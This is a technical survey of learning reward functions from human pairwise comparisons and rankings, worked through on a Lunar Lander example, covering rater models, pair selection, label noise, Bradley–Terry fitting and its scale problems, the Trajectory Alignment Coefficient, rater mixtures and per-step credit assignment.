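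Knox and colleagues had already tried a similar model on their human data, using V* in place of the rater's estimate, and the regret model matched or beat it at every sample size. That doesn't settle the dispute, because they had taught their raters the rules and removed those who misunderstood them. The objection matters most when raters know less about the task than the learner does. *SP3O* (2026) takes a middle position, assuming only that the rater understands where the current policy is heading. This seems plausible for a lander, since a viewer can see that it is falling too fast without knowing the best time to fire the engine.

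The wording of the question also affects the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested different questions on groups of nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference in the same task, which may be because uninstructed raters in these experiments already leaned towards regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a clear effect within one task, but the regret training didn't carry over to a new task, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. A lander team could ask which craft is better placed to land safely, though nobody seems to have tested that wording.

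### Two failures, ties and ratings

At p = 2%, about 96% of episode pairs show two crashes. These comparisons are still somewhat useful because a person may prefer one crash to another, for example if the craft came down slowly near the pad. In a set of 148 human comparisons of lander clips, people did judge some failures better than others. When p = 0, every pair shows two failures. Comparing failures only ranks them against each other, so it doesn't show that a landing is better than the best crash, or by how much.

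Raters need separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which trains the reward model to give both clips the same score. They left out pairs that people couldn't compare, so those pairs didn't affect the model. In a landing task, raters should mark two similar crashes as a tie but skip two clips that end in mid-air, too early to judge. If they mark the mid-air clips as equal, the model learns to score a sound descent the same as a doomed one.

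Ties are a particular problem for synthetic raters, the programs that answer from the true reward. On a lander rewarded only at touchdown, both 32-step segments sum to zero in 73% of pairs. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they weren't too common, but ties were never a large majority of their data, as they would be on this lander. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) adds "equal" answers from a simulated teacher to four existing methods. Training on equal answers alone improved performance, but less than training on clear preferences.

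Another option is to have people rate each episode on a scale. A rater who sees 1,000 flights one at a time will find the same 20 landings as one who sees them in 500 random pairs, but the ratings imply an order for all 19,600 pairs of a landing and a crash. The usual objection is that people use scales inconsistently, and Christiano and colleagues did find consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. In simulated robot tasks, their method also learned much better from comparisons. In Atari games, where they effectively reduced each reward to its sign, neither was consistently better. The Atari setting is closer to a task with two outcomes, where a rater mostly has to say which one occurred.

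In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The paper's method still performed only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Most selection methods are designed to find pairs whose answers would change the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see, and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks the method did worse than choosing at random.

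*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) picks the pair with the highest mutual information between the answer and the reward, which is the expected drop in uncertainty:

$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

H is entropy, measured here in bits. Suppose half the plausible reward functions give clip A a 95% chance of winning and half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the answer provides an expected 0.71 bits of information about the reward function. If every reward function gives 50%, each separate prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the answer provides no information. A rule based only on how close the average prediction is to 50% would rate these two pairs equally.

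*UBP2* (2026) scores a pair of clips by adding the average predicted chance that the first clip wins to the spread of the predictions. If three models all predict 0.9, the pair scores 0.9. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it scores at most 0.8, even though the models disagree much more. This preference for clips that already look good might show people rare landings sooner, but only once the reward model can recognise a landing and, as with any selection rule, only if the collected flights include one.

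Informative pairs can also be hard to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) points out that uncertainty-based selection may choose clips in which a robot barely moves, and people may then give wrong answers. SENIOR instead keeps pairs with more distinct motion. On a lander, this filter could discard clips of successful landings, because a craft resting safely on the pad doesn't move either.

For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random choice at equal budgets and found random choice hard to improve on. It notes that responses from a strong pretrained model are already a rich set of candidates. A collection of flights that is 98% crashes lacks that richness, so sorting by outcome should help more there than it does with language models.

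### Errors that depend on what people see

Learning algorithms often assume that raters make mistakes at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random on each pair. When Knox and colleagues added a constant error rate to their models, the predictions didn't improve.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the chance of a wrong answer, N, depend on the pair. If P is the probability that an error-free rater prefers A, the noisy rater prefers A with probability

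$$P_{\text{noisy}} = (1-N)\,P + N\,(1-P)$$

The tests trained three simulated robots using RIME, a method that detects suspicious answers and filters or reverses them. In some tests, N was higher for clips that looked alike, and in others the wrong answers fell on the pairs with the closest predicted returns.

With 30% of answers wrong, Half Cheetah's average return was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the closest pairs. With 40% wrong, the averages were 309 and 2. In the two-legged Walker, with 30% wrong, the average was lower for random errors (363) than for errors on the closest pairs (498). Each figure averages five runs that varied widely, so the numbers are rough. Methods without a noise filter often did as well as methods with one, or better. In Half Cheetah, RIME, which has a noise filter, failed to come first in 94% of cases.

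Choosing the wrong image does little harm when the two are nearly identical. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the rater in CartPole, and it got 46% of the answers wrong, mostly on pairs like these. The agent still reached an average return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, even the largest model was wrong about 30% of the time, and the goal sometimes hid most of the ball.

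This reassurance probably doesn't extend to landings. In CartPole, images that look alike usually deserve similar rewards, but two touchdowns can look almost the same even though one craft settles and the other catches a leg and tips over. An error on such a pair ranks a failed landing above a successful one, reversing the distinction that matters most. At p = 2%, with only 20 useful pairs in 500, four such errors would corrupt a fifth of the evidence about success. Li and colleagues simulated their error patterns and left measuring how often people make them to future studies. Until then, it makes sense to slow down the final second, show contact from both legs and ask a second person about touchdowns that look alike.

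### How synthetic raters flatter a method

Synthetic raters don't get tired, and they often use the same formula that the learner assumes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review reporting that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The screen showed each clip's return as a guide for difficult cases, so the volunteers might have disagreed with the true reward more often if they hadn't seen the returns.

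The advantage of synthetic answers over human ones varies by task. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, they performed about as well as synthetic answers or slightly worse. Human answers did better with a four-legged robot, where people preferred clips in which it stood upright, and in the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On a sparse task, a synthetic rater that adds up rewards gives no credit for this kind of progress, so it can also make a method look worse than it would with people.

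A synthetic rater that uses the standard Lunar Lander reward compares changes in distance, speed and tilt within every 32-step clip. Its answers therefore pass on the hand-written shaping that the experiment was supposed to do without. The same thing happens when synthetic raters use a shaped reward for Cliff Walking, a grid task with a cliff along one edge. In a fairer Lunar Lander test, the synthetic rater would judge whole flights by their outcome alone and make more mistakes on touchdowns that look alike. Researchers could then show a few dozen of the same pairs to people who didn't design the method and count how often they disagree with the synthetic rater.

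## Fitting a reward function to comparisons when outcomes fall into two groups

Once people have compared the flights, a program searches for the reward function that makes their answers most probable. It usually finds one that scores most landings above most crashes. It is much harder to recover how far apart the two groups' scores should be and how the landings rank among themselves.

### From answers to a loss

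The search starts from the same Bradley–Terry model as before (Bradley and Terry, 1952). Let θ be the parameters of the reward model r̂, and let G(A) be the partial return of flight A under r̂. The difference in score between flights A and B is d = G(A) − G(B).

A rater doesn't perceive d exactly. Suppose the rater perceives d plus a random error and prefers A whenever the total is above zero. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows, the Bradley–Terry formula follows if the perceived difference has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one:

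$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Now take N comparisons. In pair i, call the preferred flight wᵢ and the other lᵢ, so that dᵢ = G(wᵢ) − G(lᵢ). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set, called the likelihood, is the product of all the σ(dᵢ). Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when the likelihood is largest:

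$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(d_i)$$

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1-\sigma(d_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta d_i$$

Training moves θ in small steps against this gradient, which raises the score of the preferred flight and lowers the score of the other. The factor 1 − σ(dᵢ) is the probability the model currently gives the wrong answer. It is 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.993 at d = −5, so a pair the model already ranks correctly and confidently has almost no effect.

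*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures each item's value, only the difference between the numbers matters, and the answers don't depend on who gives them. Real data often break these assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting the model then yields the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If 20 of 500 comparisons compare a landing with a crash, those 20 carry 4% of the weight in the loss.

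### What the scale of the reward does

Suppose the true returns of a landing and a crash differ by 200 points, and those of two good landings differ by 5. The table shows the probability that a rater picks the better flight, first with these returns and then with all returns divided by 40.

| | Landing against crash | Better landing against worse |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.993 |
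| Divided by 40 | 0.993 | 0.531 |

With rewards at full scale, raters would almost never rank a crash above a landing, even by clicking the wrong button. Dividing the rewards by 40 allows for a plausible number of mistakes, but it also makes the choice between two landings nearly random.

Real raters probably fall somewhere between the two rows. If they pick a landing over a crash 99% of the time and the better of two landings 75% of the time, solving the formula for d gives d = log(P/(1 − P)), so the fitted gaps are 4.6 and 1.1. The ratio between them is about 4 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 for the true gaps.

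This changes how much crash risk an agent should accept. Suppose a riskier approach makes a landing 5 points better but sometimes ends in a crash. Under the true reward, it is worth trying only if the added risk of crashing is below 2.4%. Under the fitted reward, the limit is 19%. The reward model predicts the raters' answers perfectly in this example, but those answers reflect how reliably the raters choose, not how much they would mind a crash.

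### Why perfect answers push the scale up

The simplest reward model gives every landing a score of w and every crash a score of 0. If people always prefer the landing, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.69 at w = 0, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so no value of w minimizes it. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the number of training steps by ten adds only about 2.3 to w, and its final value depends on when training stops.

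If raters made a few mistakes, the loss would have its minimum at a finite w. For example, if they choose the crash 1% of the time, the minimum is at w = log 99, or about 4.6.

The same thing happens when every flight has its own score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford's 1957 work with establishing when comparisons identify the scores. Finite best scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Crashes never win against landings, so the flights fail this condition and have no finite best scores.

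Pairing only landings with crashes makes this worse. Pukdee and colleagues show that if winners and losers are drawn independently from two pools, the right score for an item is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. They note that a team could deliberately use one "good" and one "bad" source to make the data fit the Bradley–Terry model. But a lander's two pools don't overlap, so every landing gets a score of plus infinity and every crash minus infinity, and the data can't be used to tell which landing is better.

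Very strong preferences also make predictions unstable for pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example that also applies to the lander. Suppose landing A beats a certain crash with probability 0.99, and landing B beats the same crash with probability 0.98. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that A beats B with probability 0.67. If the fitted model changes A's probability of beating the crash to 0.9999, the implied probability rises to 0.995. If it changes it to 0.9801, the implied probability falls to 0.50. No realistic number of comparisons can estimate a probability that precisely. If the order of landings matters, people need to compare landings with each other.

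### Features that happen to separate the groups

A reward function can rank most pairs correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose all episodes have the same length, and 90 of 100 comparisons compare a landing with a flight that hovered until time ran out, while the other 10 compare a landing with a crash. A reward of minus the altitude at each step gets the 90 right, because a landed craft is lower than a hovering one. It gets the 10 wrong, because a falling craft gets low sooner than one that descends carefully. This reward is 90% accurate, but the best policy under it is to switch off the engine and drop. One trained lander did end up with a reward for low altitude, as the section on training the agent describes.

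The 10 pairs the model ranks wrongly produce large gradients, so training would probably correct the model if its inputs also included speed or leg contact. Without those pairs, nothing in the data would contradict the altitude rule, which is a good reason to compare landings with every common kind of failure.

The gradient itself also favours obvious differences. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) split the size of each update into two factors:

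$$\text{size of update} \;\lesssim\; \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\times k\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$$

Here h_w and h_l are the network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected items, taken just before it computes the score, and k is a constant. Suppose the representations of a landing and a crash are 40 times as far apart as those of two landings. If the model gives the preferred item the same probability in both pairs, the landing-crash pair can move the model's parameters about 40 times as far as the pair of landings.

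Xie and colleagues found this pattern in reward models for language. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, those whose two descriptions were farther apart got larger updates. Reasoning problems got the smallest updates on average, since a correct solution and a flawed one may differ by a single step. Their method, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution by the ratio of its distance to a running average of distances. It improved accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark by more than 5%.

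On a lander, the equivalent of the flawed solution is a touchdown that looks fine until one leg catches. NormBT might help the model distinguish this from a clean landing, but raters are also most likely to confuse such pairs, and NormBT would give their errors more weight too. The imbalance should shrink by itself. Once the model confidently ranks landings above crashes, 1 − σ(d) is close to zero for those pairs, and the finer comparisons account for most of the remaining gradient. This takes time, so stopping training early may leave a model that only separates landings from crashes.

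### Remedies and their assumptions

Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters. In the one-weight example, adding λw²/2 to the loss stops w at about 3.4 when λ = 0.01 and at about 5.2 when λ = 0.001. This assumes that small weights are more plausible, and the programmer decides how small by choosing λ. Myers and colleagues make the assumption in another form by treating the weights, before seeing any rankings, as draws from a normal distribution around zero. Limits on the weights and early stopping have a similar effect. All of these methods can shrink the useful distinctions between landings as well as the gap between the groups.

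Many papers include a rationality coefficient β, so that P = σ(βd). A high β means that raters nearly always choose the option with the higher return. Usually β is the same for every pair, but as the table showed, no single value suits both the 200-point and the 5-point gap. Doubling β and halving the reward gives the same predictions, so β matters only if something else, such as a penalty, fixes the reward's scale.

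Another approach is to allow for raters' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability can exceed 95%. This limits the loss from one wrong answer to 3.0, whereas without the assumption a misclick on two flights 200 points apart would add 200. But if all the answers are right, the scale of the fitted rewards still grows without limit.

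Label smoothing stops the reward gap from growing without limit. If it replaces "A is better" with "A is better with probability 0.95", for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 19, or about 2.9. But it sets the same target for every pair, even though people are surer of their choice when one landing is a crash than when one is only slightly heavy.

Margins use information about how strong a preference is. The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(d − m), where m is a gap that the preferred flight should exceed. The gap can still grow, because m only sets a soft minimum. There are several ways to get m from people:

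- Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, includes scaled comparisons among the richer kinds of answer that people can give, since an ordinary comparison carries little information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) turns a graded answer k into a margin, by default m = k. This assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. On a four-point scale, the margin for a landing over a crash could be at most four times the margin for the slightest preference, a long way from 40.

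- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks which of two preferences is stronger. The gap in the weaker one then sets the margin for the stronger one. People only have to order the strengths, but they do have to compare unrelated pairs. For a lander this seems easy, since almost anyone would say that landing matters more than landing neatly.

- *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates strength from signals such as response time and concedes that these are often noisy and confounded. A rater may be slow because two landings are close, or because the clip is long.

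### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A different way around the scale problem is to ignore scale and count how many comparisons a reward function gets right. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, does this:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_h)}}$$

C is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. T_r is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and T_h is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The TAC runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 148 pairs and no ties, a TAC of 0.62 means 120 agreements and 28 disagreements. Multiplying the reward by 40 leaves the TAC unchanged.

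In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues tested whether the coefficient (TAC) helps people set rewards by hand. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. The participants then adjusted the eight weights in the lander's reward function until they were satisfied. After every change, all 11 saw the return of each flight, and six also saw the TAC.

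The researchers trained agents on each person's final weights and flew 125 test flights per person. Average landing success was 0.63 for the group with the coefficient and 0.20 for the group without it (p = 0.042, one-sided). The first group also reported about 30% less mental workload, though its members changed the weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 in the other group.

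With so few people, the individual results say more than the averages:

| | TAC of final weights | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0.68, 0.61, 0.24, 0.41, 0.64 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |
| With the coefficient | 0.75, 0.62, 0.42, 0.73, 0.76, 0.81 | 0.60, 1.00, 0, 0.17, 1.00, 0.99 |

Most people scored near 0 or near 1. If one of the four who scored zero without the coefficient had found weights that worked, the difference between the groups would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.23. So the study gives some evidence that the coefficient helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

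The coefficient was also a poor predictor of which participants would succeed. One participant's weights had a TAC of 0.68 and never produced a landing, while another's had a TAC of 0.62 and always did. The first set gave 10 points for a safe landing and subtracted 0.1 each time the main engine fired, so 100 firings cancelled out the landing reward. This may be why the agent never landed. The second set had no fuel penalty.

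A third participant put all the weight on safe landings and set the other weights to zero. This sparse reward had a TAC of 0.73, but agents trained on it landed only 17% of the time. A reward function can rank finished flights well and still give an agent too little feedback to learn from.

The study's definition of success is also fairly lenient. The craft has to touch the pad with at least one leg, but it does not have to stay there.

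### Learning the weights from 148 comparisons

Since tuning by hand was so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights. TAC itself is no use for this, because it changes in jumps and has no helpful gradient. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$L_{\text{Soft-TAC}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh(\alpha d_i)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, and α sets how steep it is. With α = 1, the loss for a pair equals 2σ(−2d), which is twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the wrong answer with all scores doubled. Because Soft-TAC uses the probability itself, its loss never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy uses the logarithm of a probability and has no upper limit.

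| Score gap d | Cross-entropy loss | Its slope | Soft-TAC loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 5.01 | 0.993 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.125 (two landings, scaled) | 0.63 | 0.469 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

(Slopes are given as absolute values.) The main difference is in the top row, where an answer strongly contradicts the model. Cross-entropy pushes the model strongly towards that answer, while Soft-TAC has almost no effect. Soft-TAC's weak response is useful if the answer is a slip, but harmful if the model is wrong. Landings and crashes tend to have very different scores, so a badly initialised model could start out confidently wrong about those pairs, and Soft-TAC would barely correct it.

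Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about the limit as α goes to infinity. If the answers contain no errors and some reward function in the class fits them all, the best functions under Soft-TAC are exactly those that rank every pair correctly. If raters make errors, the best functions stay the same as long as the chance of an error is below one half for every pair. The experiments use α = 1, where neither theorem strictly applies. Under the first theorem, a reward for low altitude that happened to rank every pair correctly would count as just as good as the true reward.

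For the lander, the researchers fitted the eight weights to the 148 comparisons, ten times with each loss from different random starting points. They then trained agents on the results:

| Reward function | Landing success (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.70 ± 0.12 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.50 ± 0.17 |
| Standard Lunar Lander reward | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The two losses did not differ significantly (adjusted p = 0.29). Soft-TAC did significantly better than people who tuned by hand without the coefficient, and about as well as people who had it.

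Ten reward functions per loss are too few to compare the losses reliably. The standard error for cross-entropy is 0.1667 to four digits, the largest possible for ten landing rates that average 0.5. So five of the ten reward functions must have led to a landing practically every time and the other five practically never. With results this spread out, an experiment would need roughly 65 to 85 reward functions per loss for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. All 20 functions also came from the same 148 answers by one person, so the experiment can't show how much the result would vary between raters.

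The comparisons fix the scale of the learned weights only loosely. Across the 20 functions, the gap between the weight for a safe landing and the weight for a crash ranges from 8 to 132. Yet their TACs are all between 0.80 and 0.88, so if there are no ties, the functions agree with about 90 to 94% of the answers.

The standard reward has a TAC of only 0.62, but agents trained on it always landed, while at least five of the learned functions almost never led to a landing. This is likely because the standard reward's shaping gives equal weight to getting closer and to slowing down. In most of the learned functions, the weight on slowing down is less than 40% of the weight on getting closer, and three of them reward speeding up. The rater's preferences among failures may also have contributed, since the rater preferred a quick crash to a crash after a long, wasteful hover. That preference is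 reasonable, but it doesn't help an agent learn to slow down.

All of this work used a linear reward model, a weighted sum of eight known features. Two of them are yes-or-no values for a crash and a safe landing, so the program did not have to learn to recognize a landing. The researchers assume that the eight features are enough to express what the rater wants. This assumption is safer here than on a new task, where nobody has written the features yet.

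Neural network reward functions were also trained on raw states and actions, using human ratings of two other simulated robots. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents reached an average return of about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, compared with 2,540 with the true reward. The lander task would probably be harder than the results with a linear reward function suggest if a network had to learn to recognize success from raw states and actions.

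The choice of loss made a clearer difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program used comparisons of lap times to learn the weight on progress along the track and kept the other reward weights fixed. Cross-entropy learned a weight of about 0.5, and Soft-TAC learned about 7. Their TACs were almost identical, at 0.965 and 0.97, but the average lap took 278 seconds with cross-entropy and 271 with Soft-TAC. Rescaling the whole reward doesn't change the best policy, but rescaling only part of it can. A team that learned a reward for landing a spacecraft and then subtracted a hand-written fuel penalty would face the same problem, because the arbitrary scale of the learned reward would determine how much fuel use mattered relative to landing.

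### Raters with different aims

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a soft landing, 40% prefer that the craft keep hovering, and each group chooses its preferred outcome 99% of the time. Together they choose landing over hovering about 60% of the time. A single reward function fitted to all their comparisons rewards landing about 0.4 more than hovering, compared with 4.6 more if it were fitted to the first group alone. The reward for something both groups want, such as saving fuel, does not shrink, so it becomes about 11 times as important relative to landing as it would be for the first group.

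We can't detect two groups of raters from comparisons of two flights, because the same 60% of answers would favor landing if everyone mildly preferred it, with a gap of 0.4. Longer rankings can distinguish these cases. If each rater ranks two landings and two hovers, raters from two firm groups will nearly always place both landings first or both hovers first. If everyone has the same mild preference, about 64% of rankings will interleave landings and hovers.

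This is why Myers and colleagues asked for rankings in the lander study described earlier. Their model is a mixture of M reward functions. For a ranking of K flights, listed from best to worst as ξ₁ to ξ_K,

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{G_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{G_m(\xi_j)}}$$

Here α_m is the share of answers that come from goal m, and G_m is the return under that goal's reward function. The product describes someone who picks the best flight, then the best of those left, and so on. With K = 2 and M = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

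In theory, unlimited rankings identify the mixture if M ≤ (⌊(K − 2)/2⌋)!, a condition that two goals meet when people rank at least six flights at a time. The participants ranked six, which is much more work than choosing between two.

After 15 rankings per participant, the mixture gave new rankings an average log-likelihood of −5.91, where higher is better. Guessing at random among the 720 possible orders scores −6.58, so the mixture predicted participants' rankings somewhat better than chance. A single-reward baseline scored −8.23, worse than guessing, but it only added up the features of each top-ranked flight. A properly fitted single reward would probably have done better. The eight features included the standard Lunar Lander score and whether the craft had landed properly, which made the learning problem easier.

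The number of goals has to be chosen in advance. In a simulation with five goals, models with five or seven reward functions did best, and only a model with one did significantly worse, so it seems safer to guess high. Someone still has to decide which learned reward the agent should pursue.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use a mixture in a different sense. Their reward model contains four sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given clip:

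$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma)$$

In this formula σ is the clip, r̂ₜᵏ is expert k's reward at step t, and the weights g_k add up to 1. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty that stops the router from relying on one expert. The weights depend on the clip and not on the rater, so a clip gets the same score whoever judges it. PrefMoE can therefore apply different standards to different kinds of flight, but it can't represent two people who want opposite things from the same flight. The method of Myers and colleagues is the right one for the "land softly" and "stay in the air" groups.

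With labels from 100 crowd workers, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on six simulated running tasks, against 77.4 for the same network with one expert. When Yuan and colleagues used labels from only 10 workers, the difference was negligible. In a large maze where the only true reward is for reaching the goal, the scores were 6.4 for a simpler model that scores each step separately, 36.8 with one expert, and 44.8 with four, so most of the improvement came from looking at the whole clip.

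On a door-opening task, the single expert succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for multiple experts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that raters all judge this task by the moment of contact with the door, so the experts have nothing to specialise in. A task where everyone wants a landing is closer to door opening than to the running tasks, so extra experts would probably add little.

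## Finding which moments earned the outcome

A person's preference for one flight over another is a single label covering hundreds of steps. The agent trains on a reward for each step, so the reward model has to assign credit to the steps responsible for the preference. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't help, because it uses only the sum of the rewards. If a 250-step landing has a return of 1, the first 249 rewards could be anything, as long as the last one brings the total to 1.

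In practice a reward model has less freedom than that, since it usually gives the same reward to the same state in every flight. But when there are few labels, a neural network can still fit them with many different reward functions. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) points out that which one training produces is more or less arbitrary. That function can give every flight in the data the right total while getting the rewards within each flight wrong, and it is then likely to fail on flights that nobody judged.

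### A five-step landing

A simplified landing has five steps: high, descending, braking, low and slow, and touchdown. Its return is 1. The simplest rule, equal sharing, gives each step 0.2, so the first step gets as much credit as the touchdown.

Now add a crash with a return of −1. It starts the same way, but the craft never brakes, so it comes in low and fast and hits the ground. Equal sharing gives each of its steps −0.2. The first two states occur in both flights, and the best single value for them is the average, 0. Here is the result next to two other rules, with the landing's reward first where the flights differ:

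| Rule | High | Descending | Braking / not braking | Low and slow / low and fast | Touchdown / crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| Equal sharing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 / −0.2 | 0.2 / −0.2 | 0.2 / −0.2 |
| Braking only | 0 | 0 | 1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All three rules rank the landing above the crash. A third flight brakes well and comes in slowly, then catches a leg and tips over. Its total is −1 if only the outcome counts, 0.2 under equal sharing and 1 if only braking counts. Under the last two rules, this crash scores higher than hovering at the top, which earns 0. The first two flights could not have exposed this mistake, so people need to judge some flights that go wrong late.

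Equal sharing assumes every step contributed equally. Over many flights, each state ends up with the average return of the flights that passed through it, divided by their length. The reward therefore measures how promising a state is, and the agent collects it at every step it stays there. If four in five flights land, "high" earns 0.12 per step. If the episode also ends at touchdown, hovering at the top for eight steps earns 0.96, more than the 0.84 for landing in five steps. Equal sharing also caused a failure in a maze, described in the section on training the agent.

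Equal sharing does little harm on other tasks. When Verma and Metcalf added it as an extra training target on simulated robots, the learner did about as well as it had without it, and sometimes better. Equal shares are fairly accurate when progress is gradual, as in walking, but a landing is a much harder case for them.

### Learned weights for each moment

People pay more attention to some moments than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, build this into the reward model by scoring a clip σ of H steps as a weighted sum:

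$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\,\hat r_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma) = 1$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything up to step t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, a neural network designed for sequences, computes both. The probability of preferring one clip to the other is again a logistic function of the difference in their scores.

The researchers compared clips themselves, fitted several kinds of reward model to their answers, and trained agents on existing recordings. The scores below are averages over four datasets per column, with eight runs each:

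| Reward | Ant in a maze | One- and two-legged robots | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Uses history, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The advantage is largest in the maze, the task most like a landing. In two example clips, the weights spiked when the four-legged "ant" turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These results are encouraging, but the history-based model with equal weights also used a different kind of network, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

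The agent trains on r̂ₜ alone, without the weights, which could be a problem for a lander. Suppose the touchdown in the five-step landing has a weight of 0.96 and a reward of 1, and the other steps each have a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 0. Raising those four rewards to 1 changes the clip's score only from 0.96 to 1.00, which hardly affects the predicted answers. But the agent's total rises from 1 to 5, with four of those points coming from the approach. The comparisons constrain the rewards least at the moments with the smallest weights, yet the agent receives those rewards in full. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights during reinforcement learning as future work.

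Weights that add up to 1 also rule out one way to determine the arbitrary constant c, which is to compare clips of different lengths. Adding c to every step reward raises every clip's score by exactly c, regardless of length, so the differences between scores don't depend on c.

### Predicting what happens next

Verma and Metcalf take the weights from a different source. They assume that people judge a clip by the moments that best summarise it, and that these are the moments most useful for predicting what follows. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the history. The network's attention weights αₜ indicate how much it relied on each step. The method then shares out the clip's predicted return Ĝ in those proportions and adds a penalty for departing from the shares:

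$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

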